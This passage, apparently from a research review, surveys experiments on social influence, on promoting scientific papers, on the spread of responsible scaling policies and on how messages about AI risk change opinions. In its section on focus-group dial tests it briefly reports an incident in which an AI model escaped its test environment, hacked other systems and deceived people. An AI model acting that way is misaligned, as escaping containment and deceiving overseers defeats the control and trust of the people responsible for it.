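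The exception came when he also restricted what people could see, by showing about 550 other participants only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. When the worse option has a 93% lead, both predecessors will have picked it 86% of the time, and in those cases the newcomer had no choice. Under these conditions, the worse option stayed ahead for good in two of the seven cases, the film stars and the environmental measures. Among people who could choose between the environmental measures, 55% picked the worse one, which only 31% had preferred without influence.

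A crowd can usually undo a false lead in popularity if people can still find the alternative, but may fail to if they can't. Each choice was tried only once, which is weak evidence about which subjects are most at risk. The distinction still matters for a research group with a good finding and no audience, because people won't make an idea popular if they never come across it.

### Random votes, donations and signatures

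The size of the initial push also matters, and on a real website a single vote can have an effect. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a five-month experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive an up-vote, a down-vote or neither. According to MIT News, an up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised the average final rating by 25%. Down-votes attracted more down-votes but also prompted other readers to vote the comment back up, and the two effects cancelled out.

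The extra up-votes might have come from changed opinions or from more admirers voting. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the random votes attracted more voters, but he and his co-authors found little evidence that they attracted a different kind of voter. They concluded that changed opinions explained at least part of the increase. The herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those of economics or IT, which is mildly reassuring if we hope technical readers judge for themselves.

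Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, wondered whether readers' generosity towards down-voted comments was peculiar to that site, and it may have been. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, repeated the experiment on Reddit with 93,019 posts and a similar number of comments. An up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a down-vote lowered it by 5%. For comments, an up-vote had no reliable benefit, while a down-vote cut the final score by 37%. These percentages are rough because a few very popular items dominate the averages. Reddit also moves high-scoring items up the page, so some of the effect comes from more people seeing them. Across the two experiments, early up-votes helped posts on Reddit and comments on the first site, while early down-votes did lasting damage only on Reddit.

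Van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil studied outcomes closer to what campaigners ask for, including money and signatures. In 2014 they reported giving help to randomly chosen recipients on four websites. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) summarises the results. On Wikipedia, very productive editors who received an award from the researchers went on to receive more awards from fellow editors. The table shows results for the other three sites, excluding the researchers' own contributions.

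| Website | Random help | Later support without help | Later support with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (fundraising) | A donation | 39% of projects found a donor | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 |
| Change.org (petitions) | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 |

More help did not bring much more success. In a second Kickstarter trial, 32% of projects attracted a donor without help, 74% after one donation from the researchers and 87% after four. The 13-point difference between one donation and four was small enough to be chance. The researchers also did not find that projects they had helped were more likely to reach their funding goals, according to van de Rijt.

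The petition result in the table was not statistically significant, so van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, ran a larger trial. They posted 400 petitions for higher taxes on the rich in American states and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from real supporters. When they excluded people who signed several petitions, the petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 more, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. This effect was distinguishable from chance but tiny, about one extra signature for every 150 supplied. It was no longer distinguishable from chance when they included repeat signers, one of whom had signed 321 of the 400 petitions.

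Far larger numbers don't seem to help much either. In an earlier experiment by Helen Margetts and colleagues, which van de Rijt reanalysed, 67% of people signed petitions that showed more than a million signatures, and 62% signed those that showed fewer than a hundred.

Perhaps one donation did so much more than a dozen signatures because a donation costs the donor money and is therefore more convincing, or because a fundraising project with no donors looks abandoned in a way that a new petition doesn't. Either way, a count of anonymous supporters appears to be a weak tool for political persuasion. Van de Rijt and colleagues expect support from friends and acquaintances to count for more, and they designed their study so that early signatures didn't bring a petition to more people's attention. In an open letter from well-known experts, readers recognize the signers, and the signatures do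 bring the letter to more people's attention.

### When one contact is not enough

Downloading a song is free, so one hint that others like it may be enough. Joining a protest or delaying a product to run a new test can be risky, and people may want to see others do it first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described such decisions in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In his example, 100 people in a crowd have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If we change the threshold of 1 to 2, only the first person riots.

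The two crowds have almost identical attitudes, so an opinion poll would not reveal the difference between them. A campaign with many sympathisers may fail only because it lacked a second person to act. But since nobody observes the thresholds directly, it is easy to explain away any failure this way.

If many people need to hear from several others before adopting an idea, its spread depends on who is connected to whom. Information spreads best through a network with many links between distant groups, because one contact is enough to pass it on and a second adds nothing. Behaviour that needs confirmation may spread better in a tight cluster, where a person's contacts know each other and can reinforce the message.

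Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested how the structure of a social network affects the spread of a behavior. He placed 1,528 members of an online health community in twelve networks and gave each person six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Whenever someone registered for a new health forum, the system emailed that person's buddies to invite them too. In the six clustered networks, buddies tended to share buddies. In the other six, Centola rewired the links at random, so people had the same number of buddies but few in common. On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registrations spread more than four times as fast.

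A second invitation made people significantly more likely to register, and a third had a smaller effect. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one invitation returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. The number of invitations a person received before registering was not random, so the figures on return visits are weaker evidence than the comparison between networks.

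Registration was free and easy, and Centola expects people to need even more reinforcement for harder changes. This is plausible and fits the urn experiment by Lazzaro and colleagues, in which people wanted more company when they were less certain of the odds. But if even a few people will act after one contact, links to distant groups can start the behaviour in many places at once, and a promoter who stays within one cluster loses that advantage.

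### How large a minority has to be

If adoption depends on thresholds, a small group could also overturn an established custom by reaching the right size. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this online. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the researchers paid people in ten groups of 20 for agreeing on a linguistic norm, in effect a shared name for something. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates pushed persistently for a different one. They failed when they made up less than 25% of the group, but consistently succeeded when they reached the critical size.

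The 25% figure that campaigners like is not universal, and Centola and colleagues expect the critical size to vary between settings. Their participants had no reason to prefer one name to another and earned money only by matching each other, so switching paid off as soon as enough others seemed likely to switch. Everyone in a group could also meet everyone else. In a dispute over AI regulation, some people lose money or power if the rule changes, and they can be as stubborn as the campaigners. An experiment with a second set of confederates defending the old name would have been closer to such a dispute.

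### What carries over to scientific and political ideas

Judging by the experiments, a little early help is better than a long campaign to look popular. A group with a new safety test would probably gain more from its first visible user than from its tenth. But the experimenters could supply the first supporter themselves, while honest promoters have to persuade someone. If they can't, the idea may have a problem that popularity won't fix.

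How widely the group should spread its effort depends on what it wants people to do. Someone with time for 60 conversations could speak to 60 developers once or to 20 developers three times. Speaking to 60 is better for announcing that a test is flawed, but speaking to 20 repeatedly may be better for getting companies to replace it, especially if the 20 work together and can also hear about it from each other.

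The evidence also suggests that popularity does little to help a very bad option succeed. In a wine-tasting experiment by Robb Willer and colleagues, which van de Rijt also reanalysed, the researchers secretly spoiled a wine with vinegar, and participants learned that four earlier tasters had preferred it. Only 17% rated it above the same wine without the vinegar.

But anyone can taste vinegar, whereas the faults of a safety test may appear only years later, or only to specialists, and most voters will never find out whether a law worked. The experiments also define quality as whatever people prefer when they can't see what others chose. That is reasonable for songs but not for scientific claims, because an appealing falsehood would count as high quality, and the self-correction that van de Rijt found would help it recover from a bad start.

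His results also don't apply, as he points out, where an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it. Safety tests are partly like this, because developers who use the same test can compare their results. So an early lead could keep a weak test in use even after everyone knows of a better one, whereas a weak song in the same position would probably fade.

Scientific papers lie in between. Researchers can judge a paper in their own field much better than teenagers can predict a hit, and they can cite a rival paper without giving anything up. But they have far more than 48 papers to choose from, and their expertise can't help them judge papers they never open.

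## How researchers' promotion of their work affects its use by other experts

Researchers have run about a dozen experiments on whether promoting a paper brings it more readers, more citations, or both. Most used Twitter posts about medical papers. The posts sometimes bring more readers. Whether they bring more citations is harder to tell, because the effect is probably small and most of the trials were small.

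### Trials of social media posts

Branch and colleagues, a group of eleven scientists, tweeted randomly chosen papers and tracked downloads and citations. In the five journals with download data, tweeted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as untweeted papers on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the day after. The gap then became erratic. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in Web of Science and 12% more in Google Scholar, but neither difference was statistically significant.

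The jump in downloads started from a very low base. The average tweet led to 18 clicks through to the paper. Vieli, Battilana and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, counted nearly 900 website visits per paper over two years, so 18 more would be an increase of about 2%. Their papers collected roughly one citation for every 40 downloads. Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues (2020), in *If I tweet will you cite later*, studied a public health journal whose papers collected one for every 110. If clicks from a tweet lead to citations at similar rates, the 18 extra visits would add 2% to 4% to a paper's citations. The true figure could be higher, since the first tweet prompted others, and the tweeted papers ended up with twice as many tweets as the rest.

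The trial was too small to detect an effect of that size. The authors calculated that the 12% difference would have been significant with 330 tweeted papers and the 7% difference with 770, but they had only 110. Even those numbers are too low for a reliable test, because a trial just large enough to make the observed difference significant would miss a real effect of that size about half the time.

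Journals have mostly run their own trials, with similar problems. Tonia and colleagues promoted 65 of 130 papers in the *International Journal of Public Health* on a blog, Facebook and Twitter, three times each. The promoted papers had 428 downloads and 4.1 citations per paper, compared with 423 and 3.7 for the others. The report of this trial was then shared widely on Twitter, by accounts with up to a million followers in total. Two years later it had 1,100 downloads and six citations, above the median for the promoted papers but within their usual range.

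Vieli and colleagues posted once about each of 89 papers in *Acta Neurochirurgica*, and these received fewer citations than the 88 others. Betz, Giordano and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, posted four times about each of 80 papers in a new cardiology journal and also found fewer citations. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The cardiology journal's account had 416 followers, so its posts may have reached very few people.

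Two trials reported clear gains, but both results have since been questioned. The larger trial covered 694 papers in the journals of the European Society of Cardiology, whose account has over 90,000 followers. A preliminary analysis found a 43% gain in citations, but the final one, after a median of nearly three years, found 12%, with a plausible range of 8% to 15%. That range comes from Poisson regression, a statistical model that assumes the variance of the counts equals their mean. Citation counts vary far more than that because a few papers get so many. Davis (2022) reanalysed the data in *Desperately Seeking (Statistical) Significance* with a model that allows for the extra variation. His estimate was almost the same, 13%, but his range was −5% to 33%. Narrowing that range to the published width would ordinarily take nearly thirty times as many papers.

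The cardiology tweets also linked to free copies of the papers, so the trial tested the combined effect of free access and publicity. The editors had picked papers they expected to interest readers, so the result may not apply to less interesting ones. The comparison is still unbiased in this respect, because the tweeted papers were chosen at random from that group.

The other positive trial came from a network of heart and lung surgeons with about 53,000 combined followers. They tweeted 56 of 112 papers and reported that these gained an average of 3.1 citations in a year, compared with 0.7 for the rest. In *Intention to Tweet*, Davis (2020) could find tweets about only 23 papers from the period of the trial, and the surgeons had not said where their citation counts came from. When they did not share their data, he reconstructed the list of papers from an earlier publication and looked up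 the citations himself. In The Scholarly Kitchen (2020), a blog about academic publishing, he reported averages of 5.5 citations for the tweeted papers and 4.9 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The list also included 16 editorials, although the surgeons had said they excluded them.

The surgeons stand by their results. *Examining the Effectiveness of Social Media for the Dissemination of Research Evidence*, a systematic review, rated a trial with the same design and number of papers as having a low risk of bias. But such ratings are based mostly on the methods a paper describes, and Davis says the data don't match the description. His figures are safer to use until someone explains the discrepancy.

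The table uses Davis's figures for both disputed trials. The ranges for the life-science, neurosurgery and surgery trials are approximate because they are calculated from published averages and significance tests.

| Journals | Papers | Change in citations | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| European cardiology journals | 694 | +13% | −5% to +33% |
| Eleven life-science journals | 550 | +7% | −14% to +34% |
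| *Acta Neurochirurgica* | 177 | −25% | −52% to +19% |
| New cardiology journal | 162 | −26% | −48% to +6% |
| *International Journal of Public Health* | 130 | +16% | −12% to +54% |
| Two surgery journals | 112 | +12% | −18% to +54% |

The trials' estimates vary about as much as we would expect from chance if the true effect were the same in every trial. Their average, with more weight on the more precise trials, is a gain of about 6%, with a plausible range of −5% to +18%. Promotion to large audiences may work better than promotion to small ones, since both negative estimates come from journals with few followers, but six trials are too few to establish that.

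A 6% gain would be far below the 25% that a group of four researchers needed to justify hiring a communicator. But a tweet takes only minutes to write, so even a 2% gain may be worthwhile.

The results for readership are more mixed, partly because the trials measured it over different periods. A burst of visits is easiest to see in the first few days and later becomes hard to distinguish from a paper's ordinary traffic. The editors of *Circulation*, an American heart journal, randomised 243 articles and found a median of 409 page views over 30 days with promotion and 392 without. They then posted more often about a smaller set of articles but again failed to show that promotion increased readership, according to *Not Going Viral*, an article on the cardiology news site TCTMD. However, Tonia and colleagues describe a trial in which tweeted reviews of schizophrenia treatments got 2.7 times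 as many visits in a week. Vieli and colleagues describe one at *Mayo Clinic Proceedings* in which seven posts per article raised visits and downloads over 30 days, but not citations.

### Heavier promotion

A full campaign might do more than a single post. The headache journal *Cephalalgia* promoted 24 papers with press releases, custom graphics, news coverage and posts on several platforms, and compared them with 24 others. According to Branch and colleagues' summary, citations after two years were 17% and 19% higher in two databases, both just statistically significant, and 11% higher in a third, which was not significant. It's surprising that such small differences were significant. In the public health trial, the standard deviation of citations was about as large as the average. With that much variation, two random groups of 24 papers would often differ by 20% or 30% by chance.

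The largest trial tested paid links that a company, TrendMD, places under "recommended" headings on other journals' websites. Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach (2021), in *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform*, promoted 1,600 of 3,200 papers for six months. The promoted papers had 50% more citations after one year and 28% more after three, when the difference was 10.5 citations per paper and statistically significant.

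That effect is suspiciously large. The campaign bought 60 clicks per paper at 10 cents each, so it would have produced one extra citation for every six clicks, whereas ordinary papers in the trials above needed dozens of downloads for each citation. The promoted papers also averaged 1.04 citations before the campaign began, 21% more than the 0.86 for the others. This gap was probably due to chance in the random assignment, but papers that start ahead tend to stay ahead. Brown works for TrendMD, which sells the links. Davis (2020), reviewing the company's research, called the method strong but the statistical reporting weak, and thought the effect might be greatly overstated. He also mentioned elsewhere that a single extreme paper had affected one side of the comparison.

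### Newspapers, list positions and endorsements

Some natural experiments suggest much larger effects. In a 1991 study, Phillips and colleagues found that *New England Journal of Medicine* papers covered by the *New York Times* in normal times received 73% more citations in the following year than similar papers it had not covered. Papers that its journalists chose during a strike, when readers never saw the coverage, had no advantage. So publicity seems to have caused most of the usual gap. However, the strike lasted only about three months, and so few papers qualified that the study could have missed a real advantage.

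A cleaner example comes from physicists, many of whom follow new work through arXiv, a preprint server that sends out a daily list of papers in each field. Papers are listed by submission time, and some authors try to submit first after the daily deadline, while others reach the top by accident. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) separated these two groups and compared their citations years later with those of papers lower down. Even papers that reached the top by accident had a median number of citations 44% higher in astrophysics, and 38% and 71% higher in two branches of high-energy theory. Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, found that papers near the end of the list also benefited. A second page on the website showed the list in reverse order, and in some fields most web readers used it.

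A single day's position on a list therefore seems to increase citations several times as much as a tweet from a scientist with 15,000 followers. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because Haque and Ginsparg had to infer which authors were at the top by accident, and some of the attention came at the expense of papers lower down. But the audiences also differ. Readers of the daily list in high-energy theory are mostly physicists looking for work to build on. Branch and colleagues point out that large Twitter accounts typically have as many followers among the public, who almost never write papers, as among scientists.

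Economists are a case in between, because many of them used Twitter to follow each other's work. Önder (2023) studied columns on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research. More interesting columns probably attract both more tweets and more citations, so the study relied on differences in tweeting that came from when a column appeared. It estimated that having at least one tweet raised citations by 16% to 25%. This assumes that timing affects citations only through Twitter. If a well-timed column also gets more readers on the website itself, the estimate wrongly attributes their citations to Twitter.

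A few accounts that post daily selections of new AI papers have become an important way to find them. Weissburg and colleagues (2024) compared papers shared by two of the best-known accounts with papers matched on publication year, venue and topic. The median citation count of the shared papers was two to three times that of the matched papers. The people running the accounts presumably share the papers they find most promising, so this difference is best read as an upper limit on the effect of sharing, which is probably much smaller.

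A trial in the economics job market measured how promotion affects both the attention a paper gets and its author's success with employers. For *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tweeted about the main research paper of each of 519 candidates. For a random half, they arranged for an established economist in the candidate's field to share the tweet with a comment. These tweets got 441% more views than the others, and the candidates in this group received about one more invitation to visit a campus, on top of an average of 5.4. Women in this group also got 0.9 more job offers, on top of an average of three.

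The effect was stronger when the economist who shared the tweet was highly cited, which suggests that the endorsement mattered as well as the exposure. It was also stronger for candidates from top universities, so this kind of promotion may do the least for people with the fewest advantages. *Can a tweet become a job offer* (Hindi, 2026) found no significant effect on first-round interviews, even though these come before campus visits and being noticed should matter most at that stage. Perhaps the tweets helped employers choose among people they had already met. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because the study examined several outcomes and subgroups.

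Critics said the trial was unethical because helping some candidates must hurt others. The researchers replied that some economics jobs go unfilled every year, so better matching can create extra hires.

These results suggest that a group with a new safety test is more likely to get the right specialists to use it if a respected specialist recommends it in a channel they already read than if the group posts about it to a large general audience. The general post is easier to arrange and will look more successful because it gets views and likes.

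### Promotional wording and jargon

Researchers also promote their work through the words they use to describe it. Peng and colleagues (2024) counted promotional words, such as "unprecedented" and "groundbreaking", in tens of thousands of funded and rejected grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Applications with the most promotional language were up to twice as likely to be funded as those with the least. Among the funded applications, those with more promotional language led to research that was cited more. Stavrova and colleagues (2025) studied about 130,000 abstracts and found that those with more promotional language also received more citations and more public attention.

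Neither study shows that adding promotional words would help. Peng and colleagues also found that more innovative proposals used more promotional language, possibly because words like "unprecedented" described them accurately.

*Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in 2.7 million patent applications, where those with more promotional language did worse. A likely reason is that patent examiners and grant reviewers have different jobs. A grant reviewer has to guess which project might turn out to be important, and enthusiasm may help convey why it would be. A patent examiner checks specific claims against earlier inventions, and calling an invention "revolutionary" doesn't help with that. It may even make a claim look broader than the evidence supports. An engineer deciding whether to trust a safety test has a task closer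 to the examiner's, so wording that persuades a funder could backfire with a developer. But the patent evidence is also observational, and applicants with weak inventions may simply use more promotional language.

Jargon probably limits an idea's spread by making it harder for outsiders to find or understand. An economics paper from 2026 links more specialised language to narrower diffusion. Martínez and Mammola (2021) found that, among some 21,000 papers on caves, those with more jargon in their titles and abstracts had fewer citations. However, specialised papers often have specialised subjects, which would attract few readers even if the titles were plain. Jargon also saves time among people who share it. The case for avoiding it is strongest when the intended users work in another field. For AI safety researchers, this includes most officials and many AI developers.

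### How responsible scaling policies spread

The responsible scaling policy is the best-documented example of a safety idea that AI developers have adopted. In such a policy, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, what protections it will need if it finds them, and when it will stop if those protections aren't ready.

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general proposal for such policies on 26 September 2023. Anthropic, the first company to adopt the idea, had published its own policy a week earlier after consulting ARC Evals, so the idea must have reached it through direct contact. The contact was easy to arrange because METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety.

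Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued guidance that included "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI released a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, that December, and Google DeepMind released one in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul a few days later, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. By early 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published policies.

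The timing is some evidence that the public promise mattered. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the last weeks before the Seoul deadline, and it's unlikely that all three independently happened to be ready then. The promise clearly affected when they published, but they might have published without it, since their competitors had already published policies and a voluntary policy can help a company argue against stricter rules.

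Legal duties came last. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the accompanying code of practice calls for a written safety framework. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The first company policies were already more than a year old when these duties took effect, so the duties can't explain them, although companies may have acted partly because they expected some form of law. The laws can apply to companies that never adopted a policy voluntarily and make it harder for the others to quietly abandon theirs.

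The idea also changed as it spread. METR's proposal centred on a commitment to pause if protections fell behind a model's abilities. California's law requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company decide what the framework says, including whether it would ever pause. *Time* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. The number of companies with policies therefore overstates how widely the original idea was adopted.

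Direct contact explains the first adoption fairly well, and the Seoul promise explains the timing of several later ones. It is much harder to tell how much the idea itself contributed. It suited companies unusually well because it let them continue building models while setting out conditions for stopping. A proposal to stop at once might have failed even with the same authors and the same meetings. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the British government's request from that of companies imitating each other, since both influenced adoption from late 2023. The same few people often wrote the proposals, advised the companies and talked to the officials.

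## How messages about AI risk change opinions and actions

Responsible scaling policies spread largely among people who already knew each other, but a public campaign has to persuade strangers, most of whom will give it a minute or two. Researchers have tested messages about AI's dangers on more than 18,000 people. The messages usually change what people say they think. There is much less evidence that they change what people do, and the most persuasive message may not be the one that gets the most signatures.

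### What political campaigns achieve

Election research provides a baseline: campaign messages have little or no effect on voters' choices and opinions on average. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and other campaign contact in the United States. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes changed opinions measured immediately afterwards, but the change faded. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little with the sponsor, message or audience.

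Voters in a general election already know a lot about the candidates, and most of them choose by party label. But Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels give less guidance.

A message should change people's opinions more when they have heard little about the issue. Suppose a person's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, is the average of everything they have heard, and is currently 50. One new message worth 100 moves it to 60 if they have heard four things before, but only to 50.5 if they have heard 99. Most people have heard plenty about AI in general, but far less about how a model might escape its developers' control or what a regulator could do about it. We should therefore expect messages about AI risk to move opinions more than another advertisement for a presidential candidate does.

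### Changing minds and getting people to act

Most message tests only ask people what they think, because that is cheap. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also measured actions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026). They paid 14,779 British adults to chat with an AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the model tried to get the person to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the control group, it talked about something unrelated to politics. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address.

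The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. These effects are very large by campaign standards, and the researchers warn that paying people for their attention contributed to them. Campaigners can learn more from which conversations worked. The researchers told some models to concentrate on facts about the issue and gave others different instructions.

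| Instructions to the model | Rise in support for the petition, first study (standard deviations) | Rise in signing, first study (points) | Rise in signing, second study (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give facts about the issue | 0.20 | 12 | 16 |
| Other approaches | 0.07 | 13 | 20 |

Facts changed people's opinions nearly three times as much but, if anything, had slightly less effect on whether they signed. In the second study, facts were the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Helping people plan when and how they would act was more effective (21 points), and combining all the strategies was the most effective (24 points).

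Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. They compared only 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study and eight strategies in the second, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. But a campaigner can't assume that the message that changes opinions most will also collect the most signatures.

An exploratory analysis suggests a reason. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. For example, one message could convert 300 people in a town without leading any of them to act, so a poll would show the change but their representative would not notice it. Another message could convert nobody but get 300 existing supporters to write to their representative, and a poll would miss that effect.

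### Which dangers move people

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran the largest trial of which AI harms make people willing to act. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and scored each harm on an index of mobilisation. In the results, from March 2026, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all.

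The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that each harm was scored relative to the highest-scoring one. So the extinction message's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers acted. If reading about environmental harm made an extra 7% of people willing to act, the extinction message might have added 1%, or quite a bit more if even the bottom of the scale represents some effect.

More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence than a stated intention, but the total includes readers of every message, so we can't use it to tell which message made people willing to sign. The petition also asked for regulation in general, so people worried about water use and people worried about extinction could both sign it, though they may want very different laws. In its funding application on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects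 to support, Social Change Lab itself listed the risk that messages that work in a controlled setting will fail to mobilise anyone outside it.

Extinction also came last in an American test. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 people. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs came first and children second. Extinction came last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The themes didn't include environmental harm, which came first in the British test, so the American test can't confirm that result.

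Forced choices are good for ranking messages, because respondents can't call everything "very important", but they can't show whether the worst message is better than saying nothing. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. The score for mental health fell mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, and a better-written message might have raised the theme's score. The researchers also didn't measure behaviour. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw a political remedy, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

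People can also be wrong about which messages would move them. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial with more than 350,000 Facebook users, run with the British branch of the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. According to the London School of Economics (LSE), people said beforehand that they would respond best to gentle, polite messages. In the trial, blunt instructions and pictures of local flooding did better. This weakens any ranking based on what people say they find compelling, although local flooding is also the kind of concrete harm that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend mentioning.

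The extinction message came last in two countries, by two different methods. This is fairly good evidence that it is a weak way to mobilise the general public when they first hear it. It is weaker evidence about legislators, or about people who have had longer to think about the risk.

### Fear, real incidents and messengers

A master's student at Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one that stressed efforts to prevent it, one that mixed the two, or no article. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% rated the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read nothing. The frightening article also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. But all three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator, by amounts too similar to tell apart. Readers who believed regulation would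 work were more likely to want it, which may explain why the hopeful article raised support about as much as the frightening one. The study used only one article of each kind, so some of these differences may come from the writing rather than the emotion.

Research on other causes suggests that strong emotion increases sharing more than it increases action. PsyPost reports a study in which moral outrage made petitions spread further online but did not bring them more signatures. The organisers of a climate experiment involving more than 250 researchers write on Resilience that messages of doom got people to post on social media but not to make more demanding efforts. A campaign that chooses its messages by how often they are shared could therefore miss the ones that lead people to act.

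A frightening prediction also has to be believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which Americans turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. In July, the script supported its claim about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script described a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

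Engagious credits the incident with the change, which is plausible, but it also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For August, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. A proper trial would randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in whether they mentioned the incident.

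*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested whether it matters if a message about AI comes from a scientist or a news outlet. 2,142 Americans read that AI was either good or bad for the environment, with half of the texts coming from each source. The source made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes, the wish to own an AI-enabled fridge. The critical texts lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5 points on a scale of the same length.

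So researchers may be no better than journalists at persuading the public, and a safety group could let journalists make the case without losing much. But this was a weak test of the difference, because the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings and could borrow their authority. The study also found a belief about AI much easier to change than a view about what the government should do, with an effect more than five times as large.

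A whole evening may change opinions more than a paragraph does. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then responded to questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and the median happened to cross from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

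The audience had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and 93% of them already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Half of the roughly 180 attendees did not complete both surveys. The study had no control group, and the speaker helped write up the results. Still, the results fit the arithmetic about little-known issues. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten who called themselves experts raised it and two lowered it.

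### Whether extinction messages distract from present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested critics' long-standing complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased algorithms, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. Its three experiments involved 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Participants read five news headlines about either AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

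The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where their readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the third and largest experiment, the estimated change was +0.11 points, with a plausible range from about −0.2 to +0.4. Any distraction is therefore probably small, at least among people who have just read five headlines.

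Although readers can worry about two risks at once, institutions could still be distracted, because an official who spends time on bioweapons has less time for software used in hiring. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

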